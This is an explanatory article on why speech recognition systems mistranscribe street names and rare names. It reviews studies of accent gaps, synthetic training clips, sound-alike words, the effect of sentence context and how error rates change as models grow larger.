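Background noise can greatly widen an accent gap that is very small in clean recordings. With other voices in the background, Gemini's WER rose to 43% for Indian accents and 27% for US accents. The margins of error are wide, roughly 12 and 8 points, but the result suggests that the gap may not stay small when somebody calls a taxi from a busy street.

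*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested speech recognition systems on names and other material spoken with African accents. Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 26% on read speech, some of it medical, and 43% on short recordings full of African names. The rate rose from 25% to 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe and from 28% to 36% for Microsoft's Azure service. Names were clearly harder for these systems, but nobody with an American accent read the same African names, so the increase could come entirely from the names' rarity rather than the speakers' accents.

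One recogniser in this test, Sahara V2, had the same WER (12%) on names as on the other material. Its makers trained it on African English. An earlier version did better on names (8%) than on the read speech (16%). Ashungafac and colleagues work for Intron, the company that makes Sahara, and Sahara's training data may have included similar names. Still, the result suggests that neither the accents nor the names are inherently too difficult to recognise.

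The existing San Francisco recordings would allow a better test because the same people read all four of these names: "Washington" and "Diamond Heights", which consist of common words, and "Arguello" and "Alemany", which don't. If the gap in error rates between speaker groups is much wider for "Arguello" than for "Washington", rare names add to the difficulty of an accent.

### From wrong names to miles and hours

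Zhou and colleagues also estimated how far transcription errors would send a taxi from the intended street. They looked up each street name in Google Maps as transcribed by Whisper-Base, a model with 74 million parameters. Google Maps corrects some misspellings, so "Alemony" can still lead to Alemany Boulevard. The researchers excluded 212 transcripts, about 9% of the total, because Google Maps found no location for them. They also excluded six locations more than 20 miles away, assuming a person would notice the error. The remaining locations averaged 1.26 miles by road from the intended street for English-only speakers and 2.4 miles for non-English speakers.

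San Francisco traffic averages 14 miles an hour, and taxis charge $0.65 for each fifth of a mile. A 1.26-mile trip therefore takes just over five minutes and costs about $4, while a 2.4-mile trip takes about ten minutes and costs about $8.

San Francisco has a little over 6,000 taxi rides on a weekday. Zhou and colleagues assumed that passengers book a third of them by phone, which gives

2,000 trips × 261 weekdays × 5 minutes = 2,610,000 minutes = 43,500 hours a year

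or about five years of continuous waiting. At $4 a trip, the yearly cost is about $2.1 million.

This calculation adds five minutes to every phone booking, including those where the street was transcribed correctly. That is right if the 1.26 miles is an average over all trips, with correct transcripts counting as zero or nearly zero. But the five minutes is described as a "per-error delay" in the paper's introduction, and the $4 as a cost per incident in the blog post. If those descriptions are right, the total should also be multiplied by the share of trips with an error, which is about half for Whisper-Base. The introduction mentions this step, but it is missing from the published calculation.

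Whether the averages include correct transcripts also affects how to read the twofold difference between the groups. If they do, the non-English group would have a higher average even if its errors were no larger, because it had more of them. The 15 models' average error rates of 36% and 54% would alone produce a ratio of 1.5, compared with the observed 1.9.

The estimate is also based on a weak model, Whisper-Base, which got only a little over 50% of the names right, whereas Whisper-Large got 73%. Curb, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the most popular taxi app in the United States, uses recognisers from Deepgram and Google. The table shows how the total changes if errors become less frequent but still lead just as far from the right place.

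| What the 1.26 miles is averaged over | Whisper-Base (about 50% wrong) | Whisper-Large (27% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 43,500 hours | about 23,500 hours |
| Only trips with an error | about 22,000 hours | about 12,000 hours |

Zhou and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because they treat every caller as an English-only speaker. But they also assume that a recogniser handles every phone booking and that drivers follow each wrong transcript without anyone reading the address back to the caller, which pushes the estimate up. They base the one-third share for phone bookings on a 2013 survey in which 36% of frequent taxi riders made most of their bookings by phone. They also spread passengers evenly over 29 boulevards, which would not happen in practice. The true total could be well above or below 43,500 hours, so the estimate is most useful for showing that a small delay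 adds up across half a million trips.

### Putting English names into foreign sentences

It would be expensive to record people with many different accents saying every street name in a city, so Zhou and colleagues tried to generate the recordings with XTTS, an open-source speech synthesiser that can imitate a person's voice.

They first gave XTTS a recording of a German speaking English and asked for more English in the same voice. This failed because the result resembled the speaker but had an American accent, or in other cases a British one. XTTS seems to have a default way of speaking each language, whoever's voice it imitates.

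The researchers then used that default to generate accented English names. For instance, they took a Common Voice recording of a Spanish speaker, set XTTS to speak Spanish in that person's voice, and gave it a Spanish sentence containing an English name, such as "Estoy en Washington" ("I'm in Washington"). XTTS pronounced the name with Spanish sounds too. Software cut out the audio of "Washington", and the researchers checked every clip by hand. The method works only for a word or two at a time, because XTTS produced unintelligible speech when they tried whole English sentences this way.

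They did the same in 16 languages and made fewer than 1,000 clips. Two speakers per language, each saying all 29 boulevard names, would make 928. They then fine-tuned Whisper-Base on the clips and tested it on the recordings of real people in SF Streets.

Accuracy rose by 116% for the non-English group and by 60% for the multilingual group. These are relative gains, so a rise from 35% to 76% correct would be a gain of about 116%. Relative gains look bigger when a group starts from a low level, and the non-English group must have started below 46%, because a 116% gain from a higher figure would take it past 100%.

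The paper's abstract gives a different figure, "nearly 60%", for non-English primary speakers, and the introduction uses it for everyone outside the English-only group. Neither claim matches the detailed results. The non-English group alone gained 116%, and the two groups together must have gained more than 60%.

The 60% figure does fit all 78 speakers taken together. Zhou and colleagues report an overall gain of 28%, which must mean percentage points. If it were a relative gain, English-only speakers must have done much worse after the training, offsetting the large gains in the other groups. Accuracy started at just over 50%, so a rise of 28 points is a relative gain of about 55%. It also removes about 57% of the errors, and the introduction describes the improvement as a reduction in error. Together AI gives the 60% without limiting it to any group. The abstract probably applied an overall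 result to one group of speakers.

On this reading, the small model ended up getting nearly 80% of the names right, more than Whisper-Large did without any special training.

### Did the model learn the accents or the names?

The clips contained the same 29 names as the test, so the model could have learned that "Arguello" and "Alemany" are likely answers, and how to spell them, without learning the accents.

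The experiment described earlier, in which Zhou and colleagues trained the model on other street names, helps separate these explanations. If the model had mainly learned accents, most of the improvement should have remained. Instead, accuracy went from "0.4+" to 0.46, a gain of at most 6 points, compared with the original gain of 28. Accuracy may have fallen, since the paper elsewhere puts Whisper-Base's starting accuracy at just over 50%. Most of the original improvement therefore depended on the right names being in the training clips.

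The researchers also trained 16 models, each on clips from a single language. These gained 12 to 18 points on average, with Russian, Arabic and German among the most useful languages. Each model achieved roughly half of the full improvement with only about 60 clips, or two per name, assuming the clips were divided evenly. Training on a language did not help its speakers more than it helped others. Vietnamese speakers also benefited from the combined training, although XTTS can't generate Vietnamese speech.

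These results are what we would expect if the model was learning names, but the evidence about particular languages is weak. The 59 people who listed a language other than English listed 12 languages between them, or about five people per language. With so few speakers, a modest extra benefit for Korean speakers from Korean clips would be nearly impossible to detect. Training on names spoken in many accents may also make a model better at handling variation in general, without helping any one group more than the others.

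The experiment lacks a model trained on the same 29 names spoken in American accents. The failed first attempt would have supplied suitable clips, because XTTS kept giving its foreign speakers American accents. If training on those clips raised accuracy by 25 points, the foreign pronunciations would have contributed very little to the experiment's improvement, whereas a 10-point gain would suggest that they accounted for most of it.

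In the experiment with other street names, people whose recordings Whisper-Base had transcribed worst gained the most, and starting accuracy explained 18.5% of the variation in gains. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that such training can still help the worst-served speakers. But chance can create the same pattern, an effect called regression to the mean. If the model's true accuracy for a speaker is 45%, it should get 13 of the 29 names right on average, but might get only 9 through bad luck. It will probably do better for that speaker in the next test even if the training had no effect.

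Suppose the training changed nothing and each person's luck in the two tests was independent. Then the expected value is

R² = e² / (2 × (s² + e²))

where s is the standard deviation of people's true accuracies and e is the standard deviation due to luck, about 9 points with 29 recordings. If s is 12 points, R² comes to 0.19, almost exactly the reported value. The real effect of chance should be smaller, because both versions of the model transcribed the same recordings and an unclear recording would cause trouble both times. To check, the researchers could identify the worst-served speakers from half the names and measure their gains on the other half. Regression to the mean can't explain the 116% gain of the non-English group, since Zhou and colleagues defined that group by language rather than by low scores.

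Other studies suggest that training a model on an accent can help it recognize names. Husain and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter audio language model from Alibaba on conversations with learners of English, separately for each region. They trained one version on a random sample of utterances and another on the same number chosen because they seemed to contain names.

| Names correct | India | Indonesia | Latin America |
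|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65% | 71% | 69% |
| After fine-tuning on random utterances | 74% | 82% | 79% |
| After fine-tuning on utterances rich in names | 80% | 85% | 82% |

Training on random utterances raised accuracy on names by 9 to 11 points, and choosing utterances with more names added another 3 to 5. However, about a quarter of the random utterances also contained names. Gemini produced the transcripts for both training and testing, so part of the gain may have come from the model learning Gemini's spellings of names.

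*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of British accents in spoken banking queries, also found that targeted fine-tuning closed much of the gap for a smaller recogniser. A large model can often already spell the names that learners mention in conversation, such as Taylor Swift. Training on an accent may be enough for the model to recognise those names, but to recognise "Arguello" it also has to learn the name.

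## Why are similar-sounding names confused when the sentence gives no clue?

People who half-hear a word can usually work it out from the rest of the sentence, and a recogniser can do something similar using what it has learned about which words tend to appear together. But almost any street name could follow "I'm on", so the recogniser has to depend on the sound of the name. If the sound is slightly unclear, "Font" can become "Bont". Names that sound identical, such as "Monterey" and "Monterrey", can't be told apart by sound even in a perfect recording. A recogniser may also transcribe an unfamiliar name as several ordinary words. For example, one wrote "a cool little" for Eccleshill, a suburb of Bradford in England.

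### Names that sound the same

San Francisco has a Monterey Boulevard, and Monterrey is a large city in Mexico. In ordinary American speech the two names sound alike, so the audio fits both equally well and drops out of the comparison:

P("Monterey" | audio) / P("Monterrey" | audio) = P("Monterey") / P("Monterrey")

When two names sound alike, the recogniser writes whichever spelling it gives the higher probability, based on the surrounding words. In a sentence about Mexican steelmakers, that would probably be the right spelling, but "I'm on" doesn't favour either. A better microphone or encoder would not help with this.

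Sound-alike spellings such as "Monterrey" don't count toward the 44% error rate for San Francisco's streets, because Zhou and colleagues accepted them as correct. They also accepted some spellings that sound slightly different, such as "Almany", which drops a vowel from Alemany. So nearly all the errors in the 44% are transcripts that would sound wrong if read aloud.

A misspelling that sounds right may do a taxi firm no harm, since a map search can often find the street anyway. It matters more when a clinic looks up a patient called Catherine and the transcript has "Katherine".

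Grammar distinguishes many ordinary words that sound the same, such as "their" and "there", but a recogniser can still choose the wrong one. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) found that a recogniser had transcribed "They're Sikh" as "They're seek", which is ungrammatical. Only 4.8% of the wrong words and phrases in their study sounded identical to what the speaker had said.

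### One phoneme apart

Linguists call two words neighbours if adding, removing or replacing a single phoneme turns one into the other. Vitevitch and Luce (2016), in *Phonological Neighborhood Effects in Spoken Word Perception and Production*, give "scat", "at", "fat", "cot" and "cab" as neighbours of "cat". Short words tend to have the most neighbours. According to *Phonetic categorization in phonological lexical neighborhoods*, "bake" has 38, including "take", "bike", "brake" and "ache".

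Among the San Francisco boulevards, "Turk" is one phoneme away from "Kirk", "Burke", "work" and "turn", while "O'Shaughnessy" probably has no words that close to it. No two of the 29 boulevard names are one phoneme apart, so the words most easily confused with them come from outside the list. Even so, the models that accept prompts averaged only 76% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues gave them all 29 names in advance.

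People use the rest of a word to interpret an unclear consonant. Vitevitch and Luce describe experiments with a sound halfway between "g" and "k". When "ift" follows it, listeners mostly report hearing a "g", because "gift" is a word and "kift" isn't. When "iss" follows, they mostly hear a "k", as in "kiss". Psychologists call this the Ganong effect.

Recognisers show something similar. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) describes a test in which a consonant changed step by step from "l" to "r". English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but hardly ever "sr". After a "t", Wav2Vec2 switched to "r" at the fourth step, but after an "s" it didn't switch until the sixth. The preceding consonant made the most difference when the sound was most ambiguous.

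The meaning of the sentence seems to influence the speech recognition model Wav2Vec2 less than the sounds do. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) looks at consonants that change to resemble the next sound, as when someone says "tem pounds" for "ten pounds". Wav2Vec2 used the neighbouring sounds to recover the intended consonant, and was more likely to do so when the altered form wasn't a real word. When the altered form was also a word, the model mostly chose the word that matched the sound, even if the sentence pointed to the other word.

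Whisper and other models with a decoder that predicts each word from the previous ones probably make more use of the sentence than Wav2Vec2, which has no such decoder. But a bias towards real words is a disadvantage for unfamiliar names, because if "Sloat" wasn't in a recogniser's training data, the recogniser treats it like a made-up word such as "kift".

### The same consonant in two sentences

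An invented example shows how much a sentence can help a recogniser identify a word. Someone says "font" with a blurred first consonant that fits "b" twice as well as "f". The recogniser receives the same sound in "Set the title in a larger font" and in "I'm on Font". For simplicity, suppose that "font" and "Bont" are the only candidates.

| | "Set the title in a larger ___" | "I'm on ___" |
|---|---|---|
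| Odds of "font" against "Bont" from the sound | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Odds from the text expectation | 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Combined odds | 5,000 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Probability of "font" | 99.98% | 33% |

In the first sentence the recogniser writes "font" despite the blurred consonant, and nobody notices the problem. In the second it writes "Bont". If the speaker had pronounced the "f" clearly enough to favour "font" by 20 to 1, the recogniser would have been right both times, giving "font" a probability of 95% in the address. A bare address therefore leads to an error only when the sound is also unclear, because it lacks the surrounding words that usually help to identify a blurred word.

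Zhou and colleagues suggest that the lack of context is one reason recognisers do much better on standard tests than on street names. Those tests are mostly longer speech, where the model can fill in probable words. Together AI similarly calls street names "context-poor".

A longer sentence doesn't necessarily provide more context. One opening in the US Streets test, "Would you mind picking me up at", makes it very clear that a place will follow. But it makes "Turk" and "Kirk" about equally more likely, so it probably helps no more than the general hint about addresses that Zhou and colleagues gave Whisper.

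"I'm on O'Shaughnessy, next to Glen Canyon Park" is more useful, but only if the recogniser has learned that the street and the park are close together. Even then, the clue comes after the street name. A decoder writes from left to right and keeps only a handful of partial transcripts, so it may have dropped the ones with the right street before it reaches the park. The encoder has access to the whole recording, but it would have to connect the park with the street before either name is transcribed.

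### What psychologists found with single words

Psychologists studied similar-sounding words long before anyone tested recognisers on street names. In *Recognizing spoken words* (1998), Luce and Pisoni used a computerised dictionary of 20,000 words to work out which words sound alike, then tested how well people recognised them. In the main experiment, according to Vitevitch and Luce, listeners heard more than 800 short words such as "cat" through white noise and typed what they heard.

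To predict the mistakes, Luce and Pisoni first played mostly meaningless syllables in the same noise and counted how often listeners took each sound for another. From these counts they could calculate how easily "cat" might pass for "pick". They multiplied the chance of hearing "k" as "p", the chance of hearing the first word's vowel as the second's, and the chance of hearing "t" as "k". They also gave more weight to common words. Their rule, based on a general theory of how people choose between alternatives, was

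P(correct) = s_w f_w / (s_w f_w + Σ s_n f_n)

Here s_w measures how well the sound supports the spoken word, and f_w is the word's frequency. The sum adds up the same product for every similar word n. This extends the arithmetic from the earlier example, in which "Sloat" was recognized as "slope", to any number of similar words.

The rule predicted listeners' accuracy well. People made more mistakes on words that resembled many others, and on words that resembled common ones. In two further experiments without noise, Luce and Pisoni measured how fast people repeated a word or decided whether it was real. Similar-sounding words slowed them down.

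These were single words, with nothing before or after them to help. "I'm on Turk" is close to that situation, so the research is more relevant to addresses than to ordinary conversation. But people and recognisers may respond differently to a large number of weak competitors. Suppose ten words are as common as the right one, and each fits the sound a fifth as well. By the rule, a listener gets the word right only

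1 / (1 + 10 × 0.2) = 1/3

of the time. A recogniser that simply picks the highest-scoring candidate would get it right, because each competitor scores only a fifth as much. It would go wrong if a single competitor scored slightly higher than the right word, even if there were no others.

### Recognisers and conversation

Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010), in *Which words are hard to recognize?*, tested whether neighbours cause trouble for recognisers too. They used transcripts of 72 American telephone conversations, about 76,000 words in all, produced by two of the best systems of 2004. The systems got 17% and 19% of the words wrong. They then built a statistical model of which words the systems got wrong, accounting for the speaker, the speed and pitch of the voice, hesitations, word length and several other factors.

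A word's number of neighbours, or similar-sounding words, made very little difference to how well it was recognised. Words with a middling number were recognised worst, which Goldwater and colleagues couldn't explain. The number of words that sounded identical had no clear effect. A word's probability mattered far more. Removing the probabilities from the statistical model worsened its fit more than 15 times as much as removing word length, neighbours, identical-sounding words and the number of pronunciations together.

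Some pairs of words caused many errors, such as "ask" and "asked", or "him" and "them". Goldwater and colleagues call these "doubly confusable pairs" because the two words sound alike and also fit the same sentences. Both "they ask him" and "they asked him" make sense, so neither the sound nor the surrounding words distinguish them well. Most similar-sounding words fit different sentences. Few sentences would suit both "cat" and "cot", for example.

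After "I'm on", names that sound alike are nearly always doubly confusable. "Turk", "Kirk" and "Burke" could all be streets, and a recogniser without a map has little reason to prefer one. Applying this idea to rare names goes beyond what Goldwater and colleagues tested. They left out the 145 words that were missing from the recognisers' dictionaries, and those words probably included many of the unusual names.

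Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, measured how much a language model helps with similar-sounding words, or neighbours. They ran Wav2Vec2 on interviews with Black residents of Washington, DC, and looked at ordinary words whose endings speakers often shorten, such as "cold" said without its "d". Shortening can give a word more neighbours. For example, "test" without its last "t" has 21, including "guess" and "ten".

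| | Wav2Vec2 alone | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 12,734 | 8,283 |
| One phoneme from the spoken word | 1,006 (7.9%) | 277 (3.3%) |
| All other wrong words | 11,728 | 8,006 |

The language model removed almost three quarters of the neighbour errors but only about a third of the others, as we would expect if context helps most when two candidates sound nearly the same. However, Mojarad and Tang trained the model on transcripts of all the Washington interviews, including the ones in the test, which must have made it look more useful than it would be on new speech. Some of the neighbour errors were probably non-words like "Bont", which a language model makes less likely whether or not the sentence gives any clue.

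Even without the language model, more than nine in ten errors differed from the right word by more than one phoneme. If the same is true of names, slips like "Bont" for "Font" account for only a small part of the errors on street names. Such slips could well make up a larger share of the errors on names, since the sentence gives fewer clues to them, but the interviews can't show that.

### Familiar words in unfamiliar places

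Rarity doesn't explain why recognisers miss the street names "Turk" and "Font". Both are familiar English words, and "font" must occur thousands of times in any large collection of text about computers. But it usually follows words like "larger" or "default", so a recogniser could be trained on another million sentences about fonts and still assign a low probability to "Font" as a street name.

A word can be common in general but improbable in its sentence. Goldwater and colleagues measured both properties, using each word's overall frequency and its probability after the two words before it, such as the probability of "Turk" after "I'm on". Each measure had a strong effect on errors even after the researchers controlled for the other, and the probability in the sentence had the larger effect. So unexpected words were harder to recognise than their frequency alone would predict, at least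 for the recognisers of 2004.

This affects what training data would help. For "Arguello", almost any clear recording with a transcript should be useful, because the recogniser needs to learn the sound and the spelling. For "Font", it has probably learned both already and needs examples of people using the word as an address.

The San Francisco recordings could provide a first test of whether only frequency matters. If so, recognisers should do about as well on "Turk" and "Font" as on other familiar names, and much better than on "Arguello". Zhou and colleagues compared the effects of fine-tuning street by street, but they don't discuss whether familiar words did better than rare ones. Researchers who accept the terms of *sf_streets* could make this comparison with the public recordings.

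If recognisers did better on "Washington" than on "Turk", the result would still be hard to interpret. "Washington" is a common word and the name of many American streets, but it also has three syllables and few similar-sounding words, if any, and any of these could explain the difference.

A better test would put the same recording of a word into different sentences. Researchers could cut "font" out of one recording, paste it into both "Set the title in a larger ___" and "I'm on ___", and add noise until the recogniser starts to make mistakes. Since the word would sound identical in both, any difference in accuracy would have to come from the sentence or from how the word joins onto it. Repeating this with "Turk", "Sloat" and "Arguello" would show whether a helpful sentence also improves accuracy on rare names, or whether it helps only when the recogniser has already learned the name.

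### Names written as ordinary phrases

Few words sound like a long name, but a recogniser can split the name into several short words because the audio doesn't mark word boundaries. Harrington and colleagues found many such errors when CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, transcribed recordings of 13 men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester. Each recording was about five minutes of conversation in a quiet room.

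| What the speaker said | What the recogniser wrote |
|---|---|
| Eccleshill | a cool little |
| Barnoldswick | battles were considered |
| Leicester | less time; less to; let's |
| Gurmukhi (a script for writing Punjabi) | good monkey |
| Siri Hazur Sahib (a Sikh religious term) | silly has also |
| Bradford | Baffin; Brazil; profile |

"A cool little" is much further from "Eccleshill" than "Bont" is from "Font". They share a "k" and some "l" sounds, but several other sounds don't match. The text expectation can make up for a poor match like this, because each of the three words is common and follows easily from the one before. As an invented example, suppose the recogniser gives "a" a probability of 1 in 20, "cool" after "a" 1 in 500, and "little" after "a cool" 1 in 50. The whole phrase then has a probability of

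1/20 × 1/500 × 1/50 = 1/500,000

If the fragments that spell "Eccleshill" have a combined probability of 1 in 100 million, the phrase is 200 times as likely as the name before the sound is considered. The recogniser would write the name only if the sound fitted it more than 200 times as well as it fitted the phrase.

About 10% of the transcripts' content was wrong. Of the 1,341 errors, 59% were substitutions, in which the recogniser wrote something different from what the speaker had said. Harrington and colleagues counted "a cool little" as one substitution, whereas word error rate would count it as three errors. They judged by ear that 63.7% of the substitutions had some similarity in sound to the original and 31.5% had little or none. Names made up 7.4% of the substitutions, or about 59 cases.

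The recogniser sometimes got city names wrong even when it had clearly learned them. It wrote "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, so something about the particular recording or sentence, such as a hurried pronunciation, must have made the difference. When one speaker talked about doing Urdu lessons in Bradford, the recogniser wrote "You can do it in Brazil". Like "I'm on", the word "in" can come before many place names, and Brazil is one of the more common ones.

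Context didn't always prevent errors either. When one man compared a Bradford accent with a Birmingham accent, the recogniser wrote "Baffin" for Bradford, even though "accent" and "Birmingham" were both clues. He had stumbled, saying "Bra-Bradford", which may have mattered more than the context. The speakers all had regional accents, and some came from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds, so the study can't show how often the recogniser would make the same errors with speakers of standard British English.

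The researchers may also have undercounted the errors. They produced the correct transcripts by taking turns revising CrisperWhisper's own output, and they warn that reading a transcript can influence what a listener hears. They could have missed an error if the wrong words sounded convincing.

Harrington and colleagues estimate that 26.5% of the substitutions would be hard to spot because they made sense in the sentence and resembled what the speaker had said, even though they changed the meaning. A dispatcher who reads "I'm on a cool little" will probably ask the caller to repeat the address, but "I'm on Kirk" looks like any other street name.

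## Do larger models get names right?

Larger recognisers get more names right, but in the tests so far even the largest make several times as many errors on rare words as on other words. "Larger" can mean that a model has more parameters, that it was trained on more hours of speech, or that it contains a language model trained on far more text than any collection of speech transcripts. A new product often changes all three at once, so its accuracy doesn't show which change helped.

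### More parameters

The simplest comparison on street names is between the original Whisper models, because they share a design and a training set and differ mainly in size. In the San Francisco test by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy rose from just over 50% for Whisper-Base to about 73% for Whisper-Large. Whisper-Large has about 1.5 billion parameters, 20 times as many as Whisper-Base, and made a little over half as many errors. It also used about ten times as much memory and ran about seven times slower, which matters to a company that has to answer callers immediately.

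If errors kept falling at that rate, each doubling in size would remove about 13% of the remaining errors, and halving Whisper-Large's error rate would take a model with about 50 billion parameters. But two models are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI has released several versions of Whisper-Large, some trained for longer or on more audio, and Zhou and colleagues don't say which one they used. Part of the improvement may therefore come from training rather than size.

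The street-name test can't show whether names improve faster than ordinary words. For that, Sudo and colleagues give results on LibriSpeech for three models working without a name list:

| Model | Parameters | WER, easier set | B-WER, easier set | WER, harder set | B-WER, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWSM base | 59 million | 3.9% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 32.2% |
| OWSM medium | 0.9 billion | 2.6% | 10.6% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
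| Qwen-Audio | over 7 billion | 2.0% | 8.4% | 4.2% | 18.4% |

On the easier set, the error rate on rare words almost halved from the smallest model to the largest, but so did the overall error rate, so rare words stayed about four times as error-prone as the average word. On the harder set, that ratio rose from 3.4 to 4.4. The models also differ in more than size. Qwen-Audio, for example, is an audio language model from Alibaba with its own training data.

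A series of models from Carnegie Mellon University and the chip maker NVIDIA largely avoids this problem. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained seven Whisper-type models, with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, on the same 180,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. They used the same training settings for every size, even where other settings might have given better results. They published rare-word error rates for six of the seven:

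| Parameters | Rare words, easier set | Other words, easier set | Rare words, harder set | Other words, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 15.1% | 2.8% | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | 10.2% | 1.8% | 23.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 billion | 9.1% | 1.5% | 20.3% | 4.0% |
| 2 billion | 8.4% | 1.4% | 18.7% | 3.7% |
| 4 billion | 7.6% | 1.4% | 16.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 billion | 7.4% | 1.3% | 18.9% | 3.0% |

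On the easier set, every model's error rate was five to six times as high on rare words as on other words. The overall error rates imply that rare words made up about a tenth of the text, yet they accounted for roughly 40% of the errors in both the smallest and largest models.

The gains also shrank as the models grew. Going from 0.25 to 1 billion parameters removed 39% of the errors on rare words, while going from 1 to 9 billion removed only 19% of the remaining errors. On the harder set, the 9-billion model did worse than the 4-billion one on rare words but better on everything else. That may be chance, since Chen and colleagues trained only one model of each size on this data. LibriSpeech is also a favourable test for these models, because about a quarter of their training data came from audiobooks.

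### Better spelling, and more fluent mistakes

Chen and colleagues also tested how well their models choose between spellings that sound the same. They used Japanese and the Mandarin of Taiwan, where such choices are much more common than in English. The Japanese word "hashi", for example, can be written in either of two phonetic scripts or with the character for "bridge". The researchers scored each transcript twice, once on the exact characters and once after converting everything to a single writing system, so that only the sounds counted.

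Larger models were much better at choosing the exact characters but only slightly better at recognizing the sounds, because the small models were already good at that. In Taiwanese Mandarin, the smallest model got 50.2% of the characters wrong, the 1-billion-parameter model 31.0%, and the 18-billion-parameter model 18.7%.

Some of that gain may come from using the right script rather than choosing the right word. Taiwan uses traditional characters and mainland China uses simplified ones, so a small model could lose many points just by writing in the wrong one. In Japanese, where this problem doesn't arise, the error rate fell from 14.7% to 7.8% by 1 billion parameters and then hardly changed. So spelling choice improved with size in both languages, but in Japanese it levelled off early too.

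By analogy, a larger English recogniser might be better at choosing between "Monterey" and "Monterrey". But this can't explain much of Whisper's improvement on the San Francisco streets, because the scoring there accepted spellings that sound the same. Whisper-Large must have done better mainly on names that Whisper-Base transcribed as something that sounds different. The two results are compatible, since Whisper-Base has less than a third as many parameters as the smallest OWLS model, and enlarging a model that small may still make it much better at recognising sounds.

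Larger models' mistakes can also make more sense. Chen and colleagues gave their models recordings in Afrikaans, Thai and Vietnamese but set them to transcribe English, which forced them to turn unfamiliar sounds into English words. Thirteen volunteers rated how sensible the results were from 1 to 5. The smallest model averaged 1.9, the 9-billion-parameter model 4.8 and the 18-billion-parameter model 4.4, though the sizes in between didn't improve steadily. The researchers had left out recordings with an average rating below 3, so the scores cover only recordings that tended to produce sensible mistakes.

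One of the Afrikaans sentences means "All citizens of Vatican City are Roman Catholic". The smallest model transcribed it as "Alabarkers fan diva", and the 9-billion-parameter model transcribed it as "All the birds catch the worm." The first transcript is obviously wrong, but the second gives no sign that the speaker mentioned a place.

An unfamiliar name in an English sentence poses a problem similar to the one Afrikaans poses for an English recogniser, but only for a short stretch of sound. If larger models respond to names as they do to Afrikaans, they will make fewer errors on names, but a higher share of those errors will look like real names or ordinary phrases.

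### More hours of speech

Chen and colleagues also kept the model at 1 billion parameters and varied the amount of training speech. They used random samples of their collection, from 11,250 hours up to the full 180,000, and then added another 180,000 hours from YouTube. Accuracy in several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, stopped improving at about 22,000 hours in total and improved again only when they added the YouTube recordings. They conclude that more speech of the same kind soon stops helping.

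This experiment measured overall error rates, not errors on rare words. The results for rare words could differ, since even more speech of the same kind adds a few names that were missing before. But a rough calculation shows that examples of any one name accumulate slowly.

The original collection has 73,000 hours of English, or about 660 million words at 9,000 words an hour. A surname that people say once in every 100 million words would occur six or seven times, or about 13 times if the hours doubled. The collection would need more than 550,000 hours of English to reach 50 occurrences, the level below which the smaller OWSM model did worst. By contrast, a trillion words of text would contain the surname 10,000 times if writers used it as often as speakers do.

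More parameters can partly make up for a shortage of training speech. In the 50 languages with the least training data, each with less than 35 hours, the average error rate fell from 59% to 45% as the OWLS models grew from 1 to 9 billion parameters. But size hardly helped where there was almost no data. The models were also trained to translate speech, and larger models translated four other languages into English better but barely improved on Japanese, for which the training data included only one hour of speech with English translations.

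This is only a loose parallel, because translating a language is a much bigger task than spelling a surname. A recogniser may spell a regular name such as "Alvarado" correctly from its sound alone, but however large it is, it can't learn that San Franciscans pronounce "Gough" as "Goff" if nothing in its training data links the two.

### Knowledge from text

An audio language model might fill some of these gaps with what its language model has learned from text. How well the language model has learned a rare name should depend on its size and on how often the name appears in that text.

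Even very small text models learn more about rare words when they are trained on more text. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested models with about 150 million parameters, half of them trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. Each model had to pick a correct sentence over one with a wrong word, such as a boat sleeping on a mat. All the models did worse on rare words than on frequent ones, but the drop was smaller after training on more text. The extra text helped even with words that occurred equally often in both collections. So a name that appears five times may be easier to learn if the model has learned more about English from the rest of the text. However, the test covered nouns and verbs and how to use them, not the spelling of names.

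For large text models, the best evidence concerns facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. Software then checked each reference against library databases and scored it for accuracy. The scores roughly followed

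quality = σ(a · log₁₀ P + b · log₁₀ S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the formula to the data. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation. Within Meta's Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.22, while across all the models a tenfold increase in publications raised it by about 0.08.

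The formula is logarithmic, so each further gain of 0.22 takes ten times as many parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier research on another family of models, in which accuracy on rare facts also rose with the logarithm of model size.

Listing references from memory is harder than transcribing a name, because the model has to produce the authors, title and year from the topic alone, while a recogniser has the sound of the name to narrow the choice. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that this difference could matter. Large models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored facts from little-read Wikipedia pages almost as reliably as facts from popular ones, but they often failed to retrieve the obscure facts when asked directly. If the same is true of names, the sound might help a model recall them. Smaller models had stored noticeably fewer of the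 obscure facts, and most of the audio language models that researchers have tested on names are built on fairly small language models.

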